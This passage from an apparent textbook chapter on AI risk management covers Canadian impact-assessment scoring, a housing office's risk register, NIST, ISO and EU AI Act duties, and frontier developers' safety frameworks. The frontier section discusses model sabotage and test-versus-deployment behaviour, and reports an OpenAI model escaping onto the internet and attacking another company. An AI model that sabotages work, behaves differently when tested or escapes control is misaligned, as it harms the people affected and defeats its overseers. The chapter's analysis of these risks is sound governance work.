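PSPC's published answers show how the points add up. The department rated the effects of the pay decisions on rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the environment. It rated the effect on health "moderate", at two points, and the other four "little to no impact", at one point each, for a total of six. It also answered that the system would take data from several sources, need input from an internet- or telephone-connected device and interface with other IT systems. Those three answers earned four points each, for a total of twelve, twice as many as all the expected effects on people and the environment.

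The two points for health are even stranger, because a benefit raised the risk score. PSPC explained that the assistant would spare its staff repetitive work, reduce their stress and make their jobs more satisfying.

Connections between systems matter because an error in one database can spread to others. But the current version has the same imbalance, with 55 points for the data questions and 52 for the impact questions. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions, and no points anywhere else, would score 31% and land in Level II. Any real system that harmful would also pick up points elsewhere. Still, the government's proposed revision describes Level IV as the level for "very high, irreversible and perpetual" impacts on some or all of these interests, so a system that fits that description can score two levels lower.

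Better weights would fix only some of this. Suppose each kind of interest gets 1 point for little or no impact, 2 for moderate, 3 for high and 4 for very high. A system with a very high impact on rights and little or no impact on the other four interests scores 8. A system with a moderate impact on all five scores 10, so it looks more dangerous. If the points are instead 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first system scores 12 and the second still scores 10, so the order reverses even though the assessor's answers are the same. Whoever sets the weights is deciding how many moderate harms equal a very high one, because the words "moderate" and "very high" do not specify this.

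Adding scores also lets a good result on one right offset a bad result on another. The law gives an office that discriminates against disabled applicants no credit for protecting their data. But in a points scheme, low risk scores for privacy can help keep the total below the boundary for a higher risk level, despite the discrimination.

Letting the worst single rating decide the level instead would ignore the way harms accumulate. A family that loses its privacy, some income and its place in the queue is worse off than a family that loses only one of these, but both could be given the same level under that rule. A sensible compromise might be to keep the total but put any system with a very high and irreversible impact on a right in at least Level III. The total would still reflect accumulated harms, and a tidy database could not offset a serious violation.

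### Measured impacts and the harms behind them

All of this assumes that the individual ratings are sound, but a measured impact is only a stand-in for a harm. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that it can differ greatly from what people suffer. Harms depend on a person's circumstances, and some of those are left out when impacts are made standard enough to compare. For instance, an environmental assessor measures pollutants in a river, while the harm is that people get sick or can't eat what they grow.

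Their most striking case is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company worked with a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effects on human rights there. Some 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in the conflict. The consultants went through the internationally recognised rights and found actual impacts on several. For the right to security, they recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts used to incite violence. They followed the accepted method faithfully, but Metcalf and colleagues point out that they never mentioned the refugee crisis in their report. They used the word "genocide" twice, once about Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once about how the company could help victims. The assessment did have some effect, since it added to the public pressure that led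 Facebook to remove pages and accounts linked to the military.

In the Allegheny County child-welfare tool, the software itself makes the same substitution. It predicts whether someone will report a child to the county again if staff screen out the call, and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care if they investigate. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist whom Metcalf and colleagues cite, objects that neither event is abuse. Both are actions by people and agencies, and if they have treated poor or Black families more harshly in the past, the tool will predict that they will do so again. Even a study showing that the tool predicts these events equally well for every group would not answer her objection, because the events themselves may be biased. The housing software has the same weakness, since it predicts shelter stays instead of need.

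Assessors can't easily tell whether their list of impacts is complete, because the assessment is the method for finding harms and the only proof that it works is that it finds them. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the "assessor's regress". They don't think more measurement can break it, but they think an outside body with the power to demand changes can, by working with several kinds of experts and the people affected until they agree that the assessment covers enough. For this reason, they are sceptical of Canada's questionnaire. Citing Canadian critics, they call a scored yes-or-no form a shallow kind of accountability that does not require a department to explain how its system works.

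That criticism dates from 2021, and the tool has changed since. Kaye reports that the Secretariat added questions on personal data and, in 2023, a requirement to analyse effects by gender, age and other characteristics. The officials also told Kaye that assessments improve when lawyers and subject experts work on them with the IT staff, who often used to do them alone. These changes probably help assessments catch harms they would otherwise miss, but they do not create an outside body that can refuse approval.

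The best reply to Metcalf and colleagues is that a government has to set priorities somehow. It can't give every system two expert reviewers and a hearing before a committee of ministers, so it needs a common measure to decide which systems get them. Dawn Hall, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, defends the score as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. Refusing to measure wouldn't bring the government closer to the actual harms, and it would leave the choice to the people who complained most forcefully or to individual officials' worries at the time.

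This reply justifies using the score to sort systems. A rough score is good enough to decide that the housing software needs an outside reviewer and a spelling checker doesn't, and a mistake at that stage is fixable if the reviewer can change the level. The reply is a much weaker defence of the score as a finding about harm. The woman at her sister's flat, for example, can't learn anything about her wait from the housing software's score of 45. Kaye also warns that people can misread such ratings, especially where a tool comes with little documentation.

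### Canada's visa triage system

A recent study compares one Canadian assessment with what applicants write about the process. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary resident (visitor) visa applications from people outside the country into tiers by complexity. The software also finds some applicants with simpler cases eligible without an officer judging their eligibility. Officers make every refusal, and they check even the automatically eligible applicants for other grounds of exclusion. The department assessed the system as Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the system only sorts applications and makes favourable decisions.

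In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined that assessment and an outside review by Canada's National Research Council. They found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, which leaves little room to explain how the sorting works or whom it affects. The assessment describes bias testing and audit trails but repeatedly notes that the documents are not public. It covers gender but has little on nationality or money, which applicants worry about most. The outside reviewers praised the model as a decision tree, whose rules a person can read, but applicants can't read them because the department doesn't publish them.

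Das and colleagues treat the "moderate" level and the "little to no" rating as a mismatch, but the tool's scoring allows both. A system gets points for using personal data and for drawing on several sources, so it can reach Level II without anyone having found a moderate effect on anybody's rights. An applicant who reads "moderate impact" therefore can't tell what is moderate.

For the applicants' side, the researchers collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada and used software to sort them by topic into 42 groups. Three groups dealt specifically with temporary resident visas. The researchers closely read the posts in those three groups, which made up about 5% of the total, or roughly 160 posts.

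Many of the people posting were trying to work out rules that nobody had told them. One said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. Others compared waiting times and reported that the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and feared that another refusal would harm their chances later. Das and colleagues conclude from posts like these that waiting is itself a harm and that the assessment misses it. Someone can lose a job offer or miss a family visit because of a delay, even if the visa eventually comes.

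The study is good evidence that such harms exist and that a department can answer the questionnaire correctly and still leave them out. The pregnant woman's problem has no obvious place on a form about rights, health and economic interests, though an assessor who had read a dozen of these posts would surely have included it. The posts also show that reviewers can find a model easy to interpret while applicants cannot tell how it works. The 160 posts are useful to an assessor who is still listing harms, and they take little effort to read.

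The posts can't show how common the harms are. People who post on immigration forums are not typical applicants, and those who got a visa quickly have less reason to write. Deleted posts, some of which may have described the worst experiences, are missing. Das and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the posts as representative of public opinion.

The study also cannot show that the software caused any of this. The people posting did not know which tier their application was in, or whether the software had affected it. An officer refused the friend with the layover, and might well have done so before the department had any software. Das and colleagues argue that automatic approval helps people with simple cases most and leaves the others waiting. This is plausible, but they did not measure waiting times, and sorting could have shortened the wait for complicated cases by freeing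 officers to work on them. The department could find out by comparing waits and refusals before and after it introduced the software, separately for each country and each tier. The results would also give it a much better basis for its next rating than a choice between "little to no" and "moderate".

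## Managing risks from design to retirement

Once the housing office has rated its risks, it has to decide what to do about each one, check that the response works, and keep checking after the software goes live. Organisations often track this in a risk register, a table with one row per risk. Each row needs an owner, a named person responsible for acting on the risk, because nobody is likely to act on a risk assigned to "the project team".

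### One cycle at the housing office

The imaginary office's register might start like this:

| Risk | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Blank income boxes push cash workers down the list | Head of applications | Mitigate: correct the incomes |
| The software underrates people who stay with relatives | Head of allocations | Avoid: rank these households without the software |
| A clerk looks up a former partner's new address | IT manager | Mitigate: hide addresses from clerks who aren't working on the file |
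| Letters go out a few days late | Office manager | Accept |

*Manage*, part of the AI risk playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The office could transfer some risk through a contract clause that makes the vendor pay for errors. That would protect the office's budget, but the household would still wait, so transfer is a poor response to harms that fall on applicants.

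The software underrates people who stay with relatives because it predicts shelter stays, and the vendor won't build a new model for one city. The head of allocations therefore takes these households out of the software. Caseworkers rank them under the old points scheme, and the office sets aside 60 of its 500 flats a year for them. Choosing 60 is also a judgement, since each of those flats would otherwise go to someone else on the list.

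Blank incomes take more work. The head of applications starts with the cheapest measure, which is telling clerks to look for blank boxes and correct the income from the pay slips and letters in the file. To test this, the office takes 200 old applications with documented incomes, blanks the income box, and mixes them into the clerks' normal work, because people check more carefully when they know it's a test. The clerks miss 16 of them, or 8%. About 1,800 of the 9,000 households on the list have left the box blank, so at that rate the office should expect around 144 households to keep the wrong income, and probably too low a rank.

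The director refuses to accept that. The vendor changes the software so that it won't rank a household until someone enters its income. In a new test of 200 files, four are still wrong because a clerk in a hurry typed the city average to clear the screen. That is 2%, or about 36 households, although a test this small can't rule out a true rate of 5%, or 90 households. The change also creates a new risk, because a household now drops off the list if nobody enters its income. The office gives clerks three working days to enter it and adds the risk to the register.

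The director accepts the residual risk for six months and signs a note that gives the estimate of 36 households, its uncertainty and the reason for accepting the risk. The note makes it harder for the office to claim later that nobody knew about the risk.

After launch, a senior caseworker draws 100 of the blank-income files at random each month and checks the figures the clerks entered. If six or more are wrong, the office must reassess the software. At the accepted error rate of 2%, a sample will usually contain about two errors, and six or more would occur by chance less than once in five years. If the rate climbs back to the 8% that the director refused, about four in five monthly samples will contain six or more. A threshold of three would catch a problem sooner, but it would cause a false alarm about one month in three, and people would soon ignore it.

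This trigger covers only the risk it measures, so the office keeps its other triggers, such as retraining or a new use of the scores. It also adds the closure of a city shelter as a trigger. A closure would change which households enter a shelter, so the predictions could get worse even if the software stayed the same, a problem engineers call drift.

In the seventh month, the sample contains nine errors. The office finds that a vendor update three weeks earlier switched the automatic city average back on. The director suspends the software, and the clerks go back to the points scheme. They have already offered about 30 flats based on the faulty ranking, so they rerun the ranking with the correct incomes and find two families who should have had an offer. Those families get the next flats of the right size, whereas they would have been left waiting if the office had only repaired the software.

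The office starts the reassessment by correcting the description of the system, which was based on the assumption that the software changed only when the vendor gave notice. It then repeats the 200-file test on the repaired version and asks the director to decide again on the residual risk. It also changes the contract so that no update goes live before the office has run the test.

Sometimes the right decision is to stop using a system permanently. Under the office's existing rule, the director suspends the software if reviewers change more than one ranking in ten over a month. If the vendor can't fix the cause, the office retires the system. The office then has to keep its records so that applicants can still challenge old decisions, get the vendor to delete its copies of applicants' data, and tell everyone on the list how it will rank them from now on. It also needs clerks who can run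 the points scheme, which is much easier if they have been using it for 60 flats a year.

### NIST's framework

The office's cycle roughly follows the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the framework is voluntary, though some US state laws reward its use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions.

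Under "govern", the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains its staff, plans for failures in suppliers' systems and has a procedure for retiring systems safely. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, so the director's signature is part of "govern".

"Map" refers to the office's earlier work describing and listing harms, including how likely and how large each effect is. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

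Under "measure", the organisation chooses tests for the most significant risks first and records any risk that it can't or won't measure. This record is useful because people easily mistake an untested risk for a low one. Experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments. Before deployment, the organisation shows that the system can fail safely and that the residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance.

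"Manage" covers the decision to proceed, the responses to each risk and the monitoring afterwards. The playbook suggests that organisations consider alternatives that don't use AI and tell the next organisation in the chain about any risks they have not mitigated. If the housing vendor had disclosed those risks, the office would have heard about the city average before it found the problem itself.

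The NIST framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. An office that follows it would record that it tolerates 36 wrong incomes, but would not learn from NIST whether 36 is too many. Organisations may also choose which categories to apply, and NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. A vendor that claims to "follow the NIST framework" may therefore have done a great deal of work or very little, so a buyer should ask which parts the vendor applies and request the records.

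NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which carries a notice that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The published text still includes such references. For example, it asks organisations to draw on a team with varied backgrounds and expertise when making decisions about risk, and to assess the environmental impact of training models. Removing the provisions on diverse teams could make harms harder to find, because a team in which nobody has ever been paid in cash may not foresee that people who are might leave an income box blank.

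According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", while leaving existing legal definitions alone for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a retitled topic page, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. Guidance that uses the new term can also apply to ordinary software. In OCC (2026), a US bank regulator's framework for its examiners, "Super Intelligence" refers to the software banks use to decide on credit or detect fraud. The framework's components include permitted uses, risk classification, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge, much the same steps as the housing office's.

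NIST has been adding to the guidance around the framework, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft on how organisations can build their own tests, as the office did with its 200 files, instead of relying on generic ones.

Incident management is a weaker area. In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that attendees discussed gaps in preparedness, and lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the topics for future work. The housing office and its vendor could easily have argued for weeks about who should have noticed the faulty update. Until there is better guidance,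 it makes sense to settle these responsibilities in the contract.

### The ISO/IEC standards and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard from section 1, requires an organisation to build a permanent system for managing AI: a policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, reviews by top management, and corrections when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management. It adapts ISO's general risk guidelines to AI and adds typical sources of risk, such as poor training data or a system that nobody can explain. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment. The housing office could use 42005 to write its assessment, 23894 to run its register, and 42001 to keep both going after the director leaves.

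Only 42001 contains requirements that an organisation can be certified as meeting. An outside certification body, not ISO, issues the certificate. It examines the organisation's documents, interviews staff and looks at a sample of records, then returns for regular checks. The organisation also has to state which of the standard's reference controls it applies and justify leaving any out.

Such a certificate would be decent evidence that the housing vendor assesses the impact of its systems, that named managers accept residual risks, and that somebody follows up on failures. Many vendors can't show even that much, and the office would have trouble checking these things itself.

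Certification involves little examination of the ranking software itself. The auditors check whether the vendor has a process and follows it, and they may never have looked at the records for this product. They do not run applications through the software to see how it handles a blank income box. The vendor also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could properly record and accept a fault that the housing office would reject. The certificate may also cover only one division of the company or some of its products. The office should check that it covers this product, then ask for the product's impact assessment and test results. If the vendor refuses to share them, the certificate is a poor substitute.

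### What Article 9 requires of a provider

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers each high-risk system rather than the organisation as a whole. From 2 December 2027, it will bind providers of systems that are high-risk because of their use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when used as intended. They must also estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate further risks revealed by data collected after release, and adopt measures against the risks they have identified.

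For the housing vendor, the effect of blank incomes on cash workers is a risk of intended use, while closing the files of low-ranked households is a foreseeable misuse. The vendor may learn about the harm to people at a relative's flat only after release, and only if a housing office reports it. The Act calls collecting such experience "post-market monitoring", which depends heavily on what deployers notice and report.

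Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This order would have helped the housing office, whose first fix, an instruction to clerks, left 8% of the files wrong. Under Article 9, a vendor that could redesign the screen could not rely only on a warning in the manual about blank boxes.

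After these measures, the provider must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. The overall judgement matters because several small risks can affect the same household. A man who works for cash, sleeps on his cousin's sofa and rarely checks his email might lose a few hundred places for each reason. Under the article, providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

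Article 9 sets no number or test for "acceptable" risk, so the provider first decides what is acceptable, as it would under NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike those two, Article 9 is law, and an authority can disagree with the provider's decision. A bank or other company that already has risk procedures under other EU rules may combine them with those Article 9 requires.

The Act also defines terms that apply to the later stages of the cycle. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The two families' missed offers would probably not meet this definition by themselves. But if the faulty ranking also broke EU equality law, the failure would be a serious incident even though nobody was injured.

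A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the assessed purpose. Adapting the ranking to choose tenants for eviction would be an example. A "recall" takes back or disables a system that deployers already have, while a "withdrawal" stops it from reaching new deployers. A vendor whose system has the same fault in forty cities might have to do both.

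Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these duties into detailed technical instructions. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing the standards at the Commission's request, but missed the original 2025 deadline. Their first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025, and the delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Where no listed standard exists, the housing vendor has to work out for itself what counts as a sufficient test or an acceptable residual risk. A 42001 certificate does not settle this, because it concerns the vendor's management rather than the product, which is the subject of Article 9.

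### Obstacles at an audio-streaming company

The housing office had an advantage because its staff knew what to measure and had time to measure it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar effort at a large audio-streaming platform with hundreds of models. The study analysed 107 assessments and included interviews with eight employees, among them engineers, product leaders and the staff who connected product teams with a central responsibility team.

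The company had introduced common requirements for its algorithms in 2021. Its form had more than two dozen questions on each system's purpose, data, ownership and possible harms. Teams had to say whether they had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or creators and, if not, which tests they needed and when they would run them. They also described realistic worst cases, sources of risk, changes already made and obstacles to testing. Finally, they were asked at what threshold they would correct a problem. The housing office set its threshold at six files in a hundred.

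The teams found specific problems. For example, one system compiled an artist's work only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks, so musicians with small catalogues got no compilations. But many teams struggled to test for the harms they suspected and fix them. Ashar and colleagues sort the obstacles into three groups.

Some of the problems were about methods. Teams did not know how to evaluate fairness, or whether poor performance in a region came from too little data. They lacked measures of harm, baselines to compare those measures with, and thresholds for when to act. Certain systems put content together within a tenth of a second, which limited some analyses.

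Others came from infrastructure. Reorganisations had left teams in charge of old systems they did not fully understand, and the data needed for a test was often missing or poor. Systems also fed into one another, so a team could find a problem that started in another team's system and have little influence over when that team fixed it.

The remaining obstacles were about resources. Teams often lacked the time and engineers to run the recommended tests, and the work competed with other product plans. It was hard to prioritize until the company made it part of its wider goals.

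A trained representative for each product team helped by assisting with the form, reviewing the answers and turning them into a plan of work. Many teams relied on these representatives to get the work onto the product schedule. Practical guidance helped more than general principles because it gave people tasks they could finish. Employees who did assessments only because it was "the right thing to do" were not always motivated, especially if they saw the process as overhead. Ashar and colleagues found that recognition from the company helped, and they recommend including assessment work in goals and performance reviews.

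The teams also wanted worked examples, step-by-step guides, embedded researchers, outside audits, and dashboards that would alert them when a measure crossed a threshold. These are sensible requests, but the study did not test whether any would work.

According to Ashar and colleagues, the assessments led to projects that improved recommendations and search, less use of unnecessary data, and extra safety mechanisms. The researchers did not compare these teams with similar teams that did no assessment, or measure how much listeners or musicians benefited. Two of the five researchers worked at Spotify, a third was formerly a director there, and the company they studied supported the research, so the reported benefits should be treated with some caution. The reported obstacles are more convincing, since a company has little to gain from publishing that its teams lacked time, data and measures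 of harm.

### Whether the obstacles persist

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies, and found that practices have improved. In the early studies, a fairness test often followed a public scandal or depended on one motivated employee. Since 2023, more studies describe established testing procedures, dedicated jobs and regular documentation. Some companies now count documentation towards an employee's performance targets, and some have built NIST's framework into their own processes.

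The difficulties with methods have nevertheless continued. More people use software toolkits to test fairness, but many don't understand how the measures in them differ. In one of the studies, from 2023, many practitioners applied every fairness measure their toolkit offered without knowing which ones suited their system, then used the results to justify calling it fair. Generative AI has made fairness testing harder, because a chatbot can produce an enormous range of outputs and it is often unclear which groups they affect. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even the people responsible for this work often lack the expertise or training for it.

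Resources are also still a problem. More than 120 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other development work. The evidence on infrastructure is less direct, but recent studies describe inconsistent records between teams, disputes or confusion over who maintains them, and models that change faster than anyone can update the documents. A housing office that receives unannounced updates would have this last problem.

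The two counts cover the whole period, so they can't show whether the problems have become less common since 2019. They also count papers rather than companies, and researchers who look for obstacles tend to find some. But the recent studies still report the problems, so the streaming company's experience looks fairly typical.

The review is weaker on solutions. Most of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they provide much more evidence about what practitioners say they need than about what would help them. Training is a common recommendation, but trained employees still won't test systems if they don't have time. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues also left out studies that covered only public-sector developers, whose circumstances may differ. A city housing office, for example, probably has fewer engineers than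 a streaming company, though it may also face less commercial pressure.

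## Risk management at companies building the most capable models

The housing office could manage its problem with wrong incomes by counting them, because they are common enough to show up in a sample of 100 files. The company that trained the general-purpose model behind the clerks' assistant has a harder job. It can't list all the model's uses, because customers keep finding new ones. The harms it fears most, such as a small group making a biological weapon with the model's help, are also too rare and too large for it to wait until a few have happened and then adjust.

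A model can pass a large test and still misbehave often when it is used at scale. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 chances to sabotage its work, and the model takes none of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 0.3%. If staff then gave the model a million tasks a week, that rate would mean about 3,000 acts of sabotage a week. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

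A company building the most capable models can't leave the remaining risk to deployers, because a deployer may be the person planning an attack. Some of the risk also arises before release, when the company's own staff use a new model to help build the next one. Developers therefore organise risk management around what a model can do, rather than its intended use. Their published rules, called safety frameworks, state which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December.

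### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

The first step is to name a danger and describe how a model could contribute to it. One danger named in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that people with ordinary scientific training could use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon.

The company then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

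Next, the company tests the model. Nobody can test this capability directly, so testers use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory problems or trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. They have to get the model's best work, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it had probably not underestimated its models' abilities by much.

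At the same time, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It made the change because fixed tests go out of date and can miss new risks, which is true, but outsiders can check a test score against a limit more easily than they can assess a long argument.

If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous conversations, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model. It also checks whether these measures work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has built an automated system to attack its own filters. It compared the system's findings with those of outside bounty hunters between April and September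 2026 and declared that it had met its goal of matching or beating them, though it sets and grades these goals itself.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering each danger, the tests, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. It can release a new model between reports, but must publish a separate analysis if it considers the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

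Finally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, meaning that other developers' models make the world dangerous anyway and Anthropic's add relatively little. Unlike the housing director, who could refuse a vendor's product and go back to the points scheme, Anthropic's chief executive would have to refuse the company's own product while its rivals kept selling theirs.

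### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks compare

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* follows similar steps but sets two thresholds for each danger. A "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm easier, while a "Critical" one opens new routes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
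| Top threshold for AI research | Models could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| When a model meets a threshold | The company carries out its planned safeguards and reports on them; it must delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |

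OpenAI's rules look stricter, because it may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and it must stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

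A strict rule also works only if the company correctly decides when a model has met it. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, outside experts asked whether it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that the model might have to exploit a more severe class of vulnerability to count as Critical. In a statement about later results, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. This is a sensible way to treat an unclear result, because a company that waits for proof may not discover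 the capability until there is an attack.

The thresholds for AI research are even harder to apply. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which multiplies to a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. At five times the normal pace, which is close to OpenAI's measure, the gain would be about 59,000-fold. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold but far short of the second half of OpenAI's.

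The first half of OpenAI's threshold, a "superhuman" research agent, could come much sooner. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post, objects that the framework has no criterion for such an agent. The post adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

Anthropic has had trouble with its definition too, and changed it in April and July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. The company wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is some evidence against that. However, a company in this position would already depend on AI for much of its research, perhaps including its safety research, without meeting the threshold.

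### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework contained a much firmer promise. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The version of 24 February removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made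 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument has some merit, because the risk to the world does depend on what every developer does. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and a company that expects to be more careful than its rivals will nearly always find a reason to continue. The old promise also gave staff and outsiders a definite commitment to hold the company to when a pause would be expensive.

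Anthropic kept two commitments to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless, though under its policy Anthropic would still strongly consider pausing voluntarily.

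On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic had stated that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold itself.

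Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a highly capable model. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, it could argue that this requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic would do better to settle this in the policy before the next report.

The determination did not oblige Anthropic to pause, but the company slowed down anyway on 30 November. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports a training delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said publicly that no specific incident prompted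 the delay. In the essay announcing it, he also asked for laws that would block training or deploying models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would restore something like the old promise and apply it to every company.

Companies could also try to agree on limits themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but listed drawbacks. The measure does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems,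 so a company could make a model much more capable without getting closer to the limit.

### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws that followed. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act. This is the position in December 2026:

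| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Models covered | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties are for developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Documents | Risk assessments and test records for the EU's AI Office | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | Much the same as California |
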